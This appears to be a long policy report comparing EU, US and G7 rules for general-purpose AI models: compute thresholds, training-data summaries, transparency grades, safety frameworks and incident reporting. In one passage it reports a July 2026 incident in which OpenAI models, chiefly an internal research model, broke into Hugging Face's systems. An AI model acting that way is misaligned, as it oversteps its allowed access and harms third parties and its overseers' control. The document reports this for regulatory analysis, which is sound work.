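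The rule applies only to companies other than the model's original provider. As Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains, a provider that fine-tunes its own model, however heavily, is still working on the same model.

The one-third rule helps small firms, and in most cases it is fair. A company that fine-tunes a model on the vocabulary of insurance claims should not have to report on how someone else trained it. The Stack quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that firms making small changes should not be "unduly burdened".

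But the limit rises with the size of the original model. For the large model, the limit is a third of its training compute, or 10^26 FLOP. A company could use 9 × 10^25 FLOP to modify that model, more than twice the medium model's total compute, without becoming a provider under the rule of thumb. Yet a rival that trained a new model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would be in the upper tier. Hardly any company modifies a model on that scale today, and the Commission could still decide that such a change was significant.

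Compute is also a weak guide to what a modification does. Ansari lists four ways to build a model with frontier capabilities while staying below a compute threshold, and three start from existing models: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of other models, and expanding a trained model. The security company's tuned copy is a milder case. The medium model's provider has to consider how others may use its model. The security company knows best what the hacking exercises changed, but the rules for models don't require it to test the result.

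### The EU thresholds in 2026

Neither EU threshold changed in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary from the end of July, mentions no change to either in the Digital Omnibus and gives 10^23 FLOP as the current figure for general-purpose models. Ansari listed the 10^25 FLOP threshold as in force in September.

Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" change the upper threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. However, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, the Act contains no formula for the adjustment, so the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

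Many people think the EU's threshold is already outdated. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold in the following months. The internal note that LexisNexis described in February listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, so the Commission was at least aware of the problem.

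Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, and another 22 that it thought were probably below the threshold but could not rule out. The current number is uncertain but must be much higher. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed even 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment.

Outsiders cannot count much more precisely, because many developers no longer publish their training compute. Epoch AI then has to estimate it from a model's test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which would have put the model in the EU's upper tier, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below the threshold.

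Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the upper tier and keep it up to date, as far as trade secrets allow. The list would help researchers, and downstream developers could use it to see which providers have the stricter duties when choosing a model to build on.

### The US, from a public number to a classified test

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a general threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. The order also covered computing clusters that had very fast internal connections and were capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at half that speed would need about 23 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

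Of the four models, only the large one would have exceeded the general threshold. The order targeted the next generation of models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A month later, xAI released Grok-3, which was the first known model above 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Some US states have since adopted the same threshold in their laws.

The US order's biological threshold had a more immediate effect. ESM3 was ten times above it but far below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The US order treated small models as potentially dangerous if they specialised in biology, whereas the EU leaves such cases to designation.

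Trump's Executive Order 14409 has no compute threshold. Under section 3(a), the agencies that develop the classified cyber test also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's cybersecurity agency. The deadline for setting this up was 1 August 2026.

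A developer cannot look up the test or the passing score, but it can ask the government, through the voluntary framework, to determine whether a model it is developing qualifies. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order sets out no procedure for contesting the result and creates no rights enforceable in court (section 5(c) in the Federal Register). An EU provider, by contrast, has the right to be heard, to see its file and to receive reasons.

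The lack of these rights matters less than it would in the EU, because the order attaches no compulsory duties to the designation. But if officials started treating the designation as a reason to use their other powers, such as export controls, the developer would have a much greater interest in knowing how they reached it.

Size and generality don't matter under the US test. The tuned copy could qualify even if the medium model does not, because the security company trained it on the skills the NSA measures. The order does not specify who counts as the developer of a modified model. The security company itself could presumably bring the copy to the government, but it is not required to.

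### The G7, by role

The Hiroshima Code of Conduct gives no number or test for deciding which AI systems are "advanced", so organisations judge for themselves whether it applies to them.

On 28 May, the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework, which sorts organisations by role into model developers, application developers and deployers, who use AI systems that others have built. Each group can concentrate on the questions most relevant to it. The OECD tested the new version with organisations from seven countries and wants it to be easier for small and medium-sized firms to use.

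The developers of the small, medium and large models would all report as model developers. The security company might report as an application developer, because it sells a product built on another company's model, or as a model developer, because it trained the model further. Choosing the wrong category would do little harm, since no penalty depends on it.

Sorting by role helps limit the regulatory burden. A bank that uses a chatbot knows nothing about how the developer trained the underlying model, so asking the bank about it would waste its time. But roles do not separate dangerous models from harmless ones. The developer of a large model and the developer of a small translation model have the same role, and the framework leaves it to them to decide how much to write.

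By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report. They include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, but also the Paris transport operator RATP, the fashion retailer Zalando and a preparatory school. Google, Anthropic and Meta were not on the list, though they can still submit a report at any time.

### The four models compared

| Rule | Small model (6 × 10^24 FLOP) | Medium model (4 × 10^25 FLOP) | Large model (3 × 10^26 FLOP) | Tuned copy (medium model plus 10^23 FLOP) |
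|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, lower tier | Covered | Covered | Covered | Security company does not become a provider |
| EU, upper tier | Only if the Commission designates it | Covered, unless the provider proves an exception | Covered, with little prospect of an exception | Security company has no upper-tier duties |
| US, Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
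| US, Executive Order 14409 | Depends on the classified cyber test | Depends on the classified cyber test | Depends on the classified cyber test | Depends on the classified cyber test |
| G7, Hiroshima framework | Model developer, if it reports | Model developer, if it reports | Model developer, if it reports | Application or model developer, if it reports |

The large model is the only one that both compute thresholds would cover. The medium model is above the EU's threshold but was below the American one, as were most models on Epoch AI's 2025 list. At that time, setting the threshold at 10^25 rather than 10^26 FLOP meant that a few dozen models had extra duties instead of only one or two.

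The current US test and the EU presumption can give opposite results. A small reasoning model that is very good at finding software flaws could become a covered frontier model in the US while remaining in the EU's lower tier. This combination of low compute and high ability is plausible, since Epoch AI thinks o3-mini and o4-mini, two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, were probably below 10^25 FLOP.

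Video generators are the reverse case. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, although it had too little information to estimate their compute directly. The EU presumes that a model above that threshold poses systemic risk. A model that only makes videos cannot break into a computer, and there is no reason to expect it to do well on a cyber test. It may still deserve attention because of deepfakes, but the US order was not written to address that danger.

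ESM3, a protein model, would probably fall outside both the EU presumption and the NSA's assessment, because it is below the EU threshold and has no hacking ability to measure. Of these rules, only the revoked US order would have covered it automatically.

It is less clear which rules cover models that a company never releases. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI found that a research model used only inside the company had played the largest confirmed role. Andrš warns companies not to assume that such models fall outside the AI Act. A pure research model may qualify for the Act's exemption for internal use, unless it belongs in the upper tier. The US framework explicitly covers models still under development, but only if the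 developer puts them forward.

### Predictability and accuracy

A predictable threshold helps a developer most when its duties apply during training. The EU expects providers in the upper tier to protect a model against theft throughout its life, which the Commission considers to begin with the main training run. A company needs months to build that protection. If it learned that the duty applied only after testing the finished model, someone could already have stolen the model.

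The US framework mainly concerns the weeks before release, when the government and selected partners may try out a model. Testing the finished model is early enough for this purpose, and it measures what the model can actually do. Since the NSA can check directly whether a model can hack, there is little reason to single out its developer for hacking risk based on the computing power used in training.

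Keeping the contents of the test secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worry the US most. Secrecy about the results is harder to justify. The NSA could publish how many models it has designated, and perhaps how many it has tested, without revealing the questions. Otherwise outsiders can't tell whether it applies the same standard to competing companies.

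The EU starts with a predictable numerical threshold and corrects the results case by case. The provider of a harmless model above the threshold has a strong incentive to apply for an exception, so the Commission does not have to find such models itself.

The provider of a dangerous model below the threshold benefits from staying in the lower tier, so the Commission or the Scientific Panel has to discover the danger and act on it. The Commission would classify models more accurately by preparing for these cases than by raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which would move the medium model to the lower tier but leave the small model and ESM3 in their current tiers. A higher threshold would still mean fewer applications for exceptions, which would give the AI Office more time to look for dangerous models below it.

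## What developers must publish and tell their customers

Developers of the small, medium and large models compared above would all have the same basic disclosure duties in the EU, because these apply in both tiers. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as of July 2026, sets out four duties: technical documentation for the authorities, information for downstream developers, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training content. The G7 has a questionnaire that developers can choose to answer in public. The US federal order of June 2026 has neither disclosure duties of this kind nor a questionnaire.

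### Who receives what under Article 53

A provider must write technical documentation and keep it up to date, but hands it over only when the AI Office or a national authority asks for it. Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training methods, the type and origin of the data, the training compute, and the known or estimated energy use. Providers in the upper tier must add a detailed account of their evaluations. This documentation is the fullest description of a model that Article 53 requires, but the public does not see it. Officials who receive it must keep trade secrets confidential.

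Companies that intend to build the model into an AI system receive a shorter document. It must explain the model's capabilities and limitations and give these companies the information they need to meet their own duties under the Act. For example, a tool for screening job applications is a high-risk system, and the company that makes it would struggle to check it for bias without knowing anything about the model's training data. Annex XII therefore requires the document to include the type and origin of that data, along with practical details such as the model's acceptable uses and maximum input length.

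Annex XII leaves out training compute, which downstream developers need to apply the one-third rule for modified models. The Commission could probably add this figure itself, since Article 53 allows it to amend both annexes as the technology develops.

The copyright policy sets out how the provider complies with EU copyright law, especially with opt-outs. It is an internal document, and Article 53 does not require the provider to show it to anyone in particular. Under Directive 2019/790, a company may copy works that it can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the rights holder has reserved that right. Website owners often do so through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, should leave alone. The provider must use up-to-date technology to detect such reservations, and must respect them. The law firm Steptoe (2024)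 notes that this duty applies to any model on the EU market, wherever it was trained.

In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that major copyright holders had criticised the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice for offering "no meaningful assistance" when crawlers come across their work. The final Code commits its signatories to follow robots.txt and to name a contact for complaints. But complaints are of little use to rights holders who cannot find out whether a developer used their work, which the public summary is supposed to help them do.

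### The summary template

All providers, including those that release open models, must publish a summary of their training content. The rule is mainly meant to help people exercise their rights. A small, harmless model can copy a novelist's work just as a large one can, so limiting the duty to the upper tier would make little sense.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that providers must fill in. The Commission wrote it after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses. The form covers all stages of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning, but not documents that a finished model retrieves while answering a question. A provider must publish the summary by the time the model enters the EU market, on its own website and wherever it distributes the model to the public. If the provider trains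 the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

The provider reports the overall amount of training text by ticking one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. A model at the top of the middle range could have 10,000 times as much training text as one at the bottom. The policy organisation Open Future, which had proposed a more demanding template, complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission had settled for broad ranges instead of precise figures.

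The provider then describes its data in more or less detail, depending on where the data came from.

| Source of the data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the others |
| Content licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for which kinds of content (text, images and so on) |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
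| The provider's own crawling | Names, purposes and behaviour of the crawlers, dates, types of website, and a list of the main domains |
| The provider's users | Whether it used their data, and from which services |
| Output of other AI models | Names of the models if they are on the market, otherwise a description |
| Anything else, such as scanned books | A description |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of its kind that the provider used. The Commission asks for very little about licensed content because the rights holders already know about the contracts they signed. In the last part of the form, the provider explains how it respected opt-outs and what it did to remove illegal content.

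The list of domains matters most to website owners. A provider ranks the domains it scraped by the amount of content it took from each, and publishes the top 10 per cent. Small and medium-sized firms publish the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large company that scraped 2 million domains would have to list 200,000 of them, while a small firm with the same data would list 1,000.

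The lighter version shortens the list of domains more than it reduces small firms' work, because most of the effort goes into recording where the data came from. Once the domains are sorted, a computer can print 200,000 of them almost as easily as 1,000. Website owners, however, can't see nearly all of the list that the full version would give them. The relief would make more sense for the parts of the form that someone has to write by hand.

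The list has a larger gap, which also applies to big companies. The template treats Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use for training, as a public dataset. A provider therefore has to name and link to it, but not list the domains inside it. A provider that did no crawling of its own could fill in the form correctly without naming any websites.

### What providers have published

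The largest developers published very little for months after the duty began in August 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only brief descriptions of the training data in the documents released with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3. It judged that these descriptions, and a section in Mistral AI's technical documentation, fell far short of the detail the template requires.

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for public summaries of training content, starting with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and xAI. They found none from those six, but they found four from smaller developers, including the Swiss AI Initiative and Hugging Face, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026).

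The grading method divides the summary template into 242 items. An evaluator gives each item 1 point if the information is sufficient, half a point if it is partly sufficient, and none if it is missing or unclear. More important items carry more weight. The scores are combined into one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it). The summary for the Swiss model Apertus scored 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness, while the one for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33 and 25 per cent. In the field for whether the developer used public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

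More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. By 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission gained its powers, the AI Accountability Lab, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 39 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December it had found 80, including at least one from each of the six companies that had none in January. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes grades for 64 of them.

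| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

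The grading method counts the template's optional fields as if they were compulsory, so a provider can receive a mediocre grade without having broken the law. A provider can also receive a good grade while disclosing little. The image company Bria AI received an A for usefulness in January, but it trained its model only on licensed data, and the template has almost no questions about such data.

Some of the omissions are harder to excuse. In August, the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had listed the domains it crawled, although the template explicitly calls for them. Mistral AI and other companies did not name their crawlers. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl without identifying the version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter out illegal content, so it is unclear whether it did. The summaries were also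 hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

The lab's December list also names 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none, including Google's video generator Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This count is preliminary, and some of the gaps may be lawful, because one summary can cover several models if its content would be identical for all of them. OpenAI did publish a summary for the related GPT-5.6 Luna. But a provider that uses one summary for several models should name them all, and the lab often could not tell which models a summary covered.

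At the end of August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, said it had contacted developers that had not published the form or had not answered its informal questions. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not examine whether the provider used a particular book or song. Rights holders have to pursue such claims themselves.

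### The G7's public questionnaire

The Hiroshima Code of Conduct asks organisations that develop advanced AI to take 11 actions:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life.
2. Look for weaknesses and misuse after release.
3. Report publicly on what the system can do, its limits, and suitable and unsuitable uses.
4. Share information with other organisations, including about incidents.
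5. Adopt and disclose policies for AI governance and risk management.
6. Invest in security, including against theft and insiders.
7. Help users recognise AI-generated content, for instance through watermarks.
8. Prioritise research on safety.
9. Prioritise uses that address global challenges such as climate change and health.
10. Support international technical standards.
11. Control the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

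The third and eleventh actions come closest to the EU's disclosure duties, but the code has no counterpart to the EU's template and does not require a list of datasets or domains. Under the OECD's reporting framework, organisations report on themselves by answering questions about the 11 actions in seven areas, from risk evaluation to research. In the first version, they answered mostly in their own words through an online form, and the OECD published the answers on a website. It encourages organisations to update their answers every year. The OECD lists the participants but, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, emphasises that listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification.

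Sources give different totals for the first version because they counted at different times. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced reports from 19 organisations in April 2025. Its list has 20 entries, but the Japanese company Rakuten appears twice. Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university, counted 24 by late 2025. The total had reached 25 by 4 May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports binding AI rules. The OECD now calls all 25 the first round and describes them as the basis of its September 2025 analysis, but that analysis covered 20 organisations.

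Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first 19 organisations to report, along with seven Japanese technology and telecoms companies. None of the 19 came from France, Italy or the UK, although all three are members of the G7. Meta and xAI did not report.

The answers were most informative about how companies organise their work. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an early look at the 19 reports, found that large companies often focused on risks to society as a whole, and small ones on risks in their own industry. All the companies described several layers of protection, such as secure testing environments and monitoring. So far, only a few large companies used watermarks and similar tools. Some developers of open-weight models documented their training data thoroughly, while others disclosed less, especially those that sell to other businesses.

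Readers had trouble comparing the reports. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito), the OECD's analysis of September 2025, found wide variation. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) attributes this partly to the unstructured form. Observatorio Global UDLAP notes that most reports described risk management in general terms and gave few numbers. If one company writes that it tests its models extensively and another that it tests them rigorously, a customer cannot tell which tests more. The organisations themselves asked for structured answers and drop-down menus.

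Hersey also points out that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. If so, the voluntary reports partly describe what companies do because of binding law, not just because of the G7 code.

Version 2.0, from May 2026, includes several of the requested changes. Besides sorting organisations by role, it has a simpler and more structured form, adds questions about AI agents, and lets organisations refer to entries in an OECD catalogue of testing tools instead of describing each tool themselves. This should make the answers easier to compare, but the OECD's announcement doesn't mention any outside checks.

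The organisations that promised to use the new version differ considerably from the first group. Many are French, including the advertising company Criteo and the consultancy Capgemini, which is unsurprising because the launch was in Paris under France's G7 presidency. Google and Anthropic reported in 2025 but are not on the new list, and Meta and xAI are on neither list. No leading Chinese developer is on either list, and *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, from the OECD, restricts participation to organisations from certain jurisdictions.

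Reports submitted by 1 September 2026 will feed into the OECD's next analysis. The number of participants will be a poor measure of success, because 30 small firms that use other companies' models could double the total without telling the public anything about how those models were developed.

### No federal duty to inform the public in the US

Executive Order 14409 does not require developers to publish anything about their models or to give customers any documentation. President Biden's 2023 order required large developers to report, but only to the government. Both orders were mainly about security, which does not depend on public disclosure, and customers and rights holders have gained little from either.

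California has gone further than the federal government. Its law AB 2013 has required developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data since January 2026. *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (PYMNTS, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic initially gave broad descriptions and withheld details of individual datasets that they consider commercially sensitive. xAI is challenging the law in court. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to block enforcement against the company for the time being, and that xAI asked an appeals court to reverse this on 18 November. The appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November.

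### Has disclosure grown?

Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has measured how much large developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), its third edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of the indicators, 34 concern the resources that went into a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use. One indicator covers the five largest sources of licensed data, and another covers the overlap between the training data and the tests the company reports. Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers gathered the information.

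The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the index's highest score so far, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models. None adequately reported the overlap between training data and tests, so outsiders cannot tell how much a good test result reflects ability and how much it reflects answers that were in the training data.

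The fall is smaller than it looks, because in 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators, making several stricter, and added four companies, including the two with the lowest scores. The 2024 average was also higher because companies had begun preparing reports for the index, in which they disclosed information they had not published before. Still, some companies stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest.

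Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the others. Wan and colleagues trace most of the difference to information about how models are used, such as usage policies, rather than information about training data. The Code may not have caused the difference, because companies that were already open had less reason to avoid signing.

The index appeared in December 2025, too early to show how companies behave once a regulator can fine them. The increase in EU summaries during 2026 is better evidence. All six big developers that had published no summary in January had published one by December. California's law may have helped, since a company that has to describe its data for one government can reuse much of the text for another. But the timing suggests that enforcement mattered, and the low grades suggest that it has so far had more effect on whether companies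 publish than on what they disclose.

A company can be open in one format and not in another. The AI Accountability Lab's December list of models without an EU summary includes four of IBM's Granite models, although IBM had received a near-perfect score a year earlier. A company may have published most of the relevant information, but a common template does little to help rights holders if they still have to search several documents for it.

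### Trade secrets, customers and rights holders

Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping some information to themselves. Rivals can test a finished model, but they can't see which data the developer chose, what proportions it used, or how it cleaned the data. Developers make these choices through a lot of expensive experimentation. To protect that interest, the EU template leaves out the exact mix of sources and most details of licensed data.

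Secrecy is a weaker argument against informing customers than against publishing. A company building a medical chatbot needs to know where the model tends to fail and whether its training data covered the patients' languages, but it does not need to know exactly how the model was made. The developer can also share sensitive details under a confidentiality agreement, and the OECD found that firms selling to other businesses often share information privately with their clients. A low score on the Transparency Index therefore does not mean that a developer's customers are badly informed. The minimum in Annex XII matters most to small buyers, because a start-up usually has to accept the standard terms, while large customers can negotiate for what they need.

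Private disclosure does not help rights holders, most of whom have no contract with the developer. The crawler's name is among the most useful facts in the summary for them, because a website owner can use it to block the crawler or find its visits in the site's logs. Crawlers normally identify themselves to every site they visit, so a developer can hardly call the name a trade secret. Publishing the domains reveals somewhat more, but competitors can already guess most of the large ones.

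The domain list is also least useful to people with little power. A newspaper will probably find its site in the top 10 per cent, but the owner of a small blog probably won't. An illustrator who posts drawings on a large platform will see the platform's name without learning whether the developer used the drawings. California's summaries have the same limitation. A list of every work would solve this, but it could have billions of entries and would give competitors an almost complete inventory of the training data.

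Even such a list would leave out things readers might want to know. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that companies will not become more accountable while the practices, standards and reasons behind their datasets stay hidden. For example, readers who know that a developer used Common Crawl still do not know which pages it threw out as low quality, or whether that removed most texts in a minority language. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare the current rules to nutrition labels and criticise lawmakers for taking too little account of research on which disclosures work.

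The Commission recommends a less intrusive way to help small rights holders. A provider would tell them on request whether it had scraped and used content from a particular domain that was not on its published list. This is voluntary at present, but the EU could require providers to answer owners who prove that a domain is theirs. Requiring proof would stop competitors from using the service to reconstruct the whole list. Providers would have to keep records by domain, but they already need those to work out the top 10 per cent of domains.

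## Risk assessments, safety frameworks and incident reports

Training summaries and customer documentation help the people who use a model or whose work went into it, but they do little to stop someone from using a model to attack a power grid, or to stop a model from escaping its developer's control. The EU therefore imposes further duties that apply only to its upper tier, and California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. The US federal government imposed a reporting duty under President Biden but now relies on voluntary commitments. The Hiroshima Code of Conduct also covers risk assessment and incidents, but sets no deadlines.

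### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The EU's rule is short. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the law's text on a non-profit's website, lists four duties for providers of GPAI models with systemic risk:

1. Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.
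3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay".
4. Protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 leaves open what protection is adequate, how much risk is too much, and how many days count as undue delay. The third chapter of the GPAI Code of Practice fills in most of these gaps. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the chapter's full text and a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

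### From safety framework to model report

If the provider of the large model described above (3 × 10^26 FLOP) signs the Code, it first needs a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company tests for severe risks, which levels of danger it distinguishes, and which safeguards each level requires. It must also estimate when the company's models will reach the next level. The provider has to approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

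The provider then identifies the model's risks. Every signatory must examine four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

It must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk it finds, it writes scenarios of how the harm could occur.

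Next, the provider sets its acceptance criteria. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For cyberattacks, a provider might define a first tier as exploiting known flaws in neglected software and a second as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. The provider must also explain why a model in a given tier is acceptable with certain safeguards, and leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something.

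The Code requires testers to put at least as much skill into bringing out a dangerous ability as a realistic attacker would. They must have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate time to test for most risks. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless the provider searched early and found nobody qualified, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process.

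The second exception saves a lot of work for companies that release many variants of a model. It is less useful to a newcomer, because a provider must know the older model in detail, including its parameters, to use the exception. The provider of the medium model (4 × 10^25 FLOP) could not skip the external tests by pointing to a rival's more capable but closed model.

If the risks are unacceptable, the provider must not go ahead. It can filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or offer the model only to vetted customers, and must then repeat the assessment. It must also protect the model from theft, at a minimum by a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend on the attack. Providers are exempt from the security measures if a more capable model is already free to download, which is reasonable because a thief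 would gain little.

The provider submits the results to the AI Office in a model report, due by the time of release. The report justifies the decision to proceed and lists the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It also describes every relevant test and includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. If the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits an interim version on time. Providers normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The public receives only summaries, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

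After release, the provider monitors how people use the model. If the model contributes to a serious incident, the deadline for the first report depends on the kind of harm.

| Harm to which the model contributed | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
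| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. Providers have longer to report a death than a cyberattack, which makes sense if the purpose is to contain the damage, because a cyberattack can spread to other victims within hours. The first report may leave out facts that the provider does not yet know. The provider then reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submits a final report, including an analysis of the causes, within 60 days after that.

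Small and medium-sized firms can give less detail in their model reports and ask the AI Office for help with finding evaluators. The Code also scales scrutiny to the risk, but a procedure written for 5 to 15 companies is still burdensome for a provider whose model is well behind the best. The drafters warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold or give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption. The threshold has not changed, so the burden on such providers depends largely on how generously the Commission grants exceptions.

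### Who signed the Code

The European Commission focuses on checking whether providers that sign the Code keep their commitments. Signatories can withdraw at any time. A provider that does not sign must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

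Euronews (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories in August 2025. The official list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

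Meta refused to sign. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, complaining of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The complaint has some basis, because Article 55 does not mention external evaluators, risk tiers or a 20-day testing period. But someone has to specify what "state of the art" evaluation means in practice, and Meta remains free to propose a different method, though without the certainty that the AI Office will accept it.

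### The federal reporting duty and what replaced it

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how those weights were protected, and hand over the results of adversarial tests. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reporting for companies that were training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP or planned to do so within six months. Companies would have had 30 days to answer the bureau's follow-up questions.

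The bureau never adopted the rule, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The duty would have been much lighter than those in Article 55. A developer had to tell the government what its tests had found, but it did not have to define an unacceptable risk or hold back a model that posed one, and it had no deadline for reporting accidents. The order would mainly have kept the government informed about the largest training runs, and the burden was small because the order applied to only a few companies.

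The federal government now has promises from AI developers instead. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to submit to independent audits. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcing these promises. Trump described the commitment as "morally binding."

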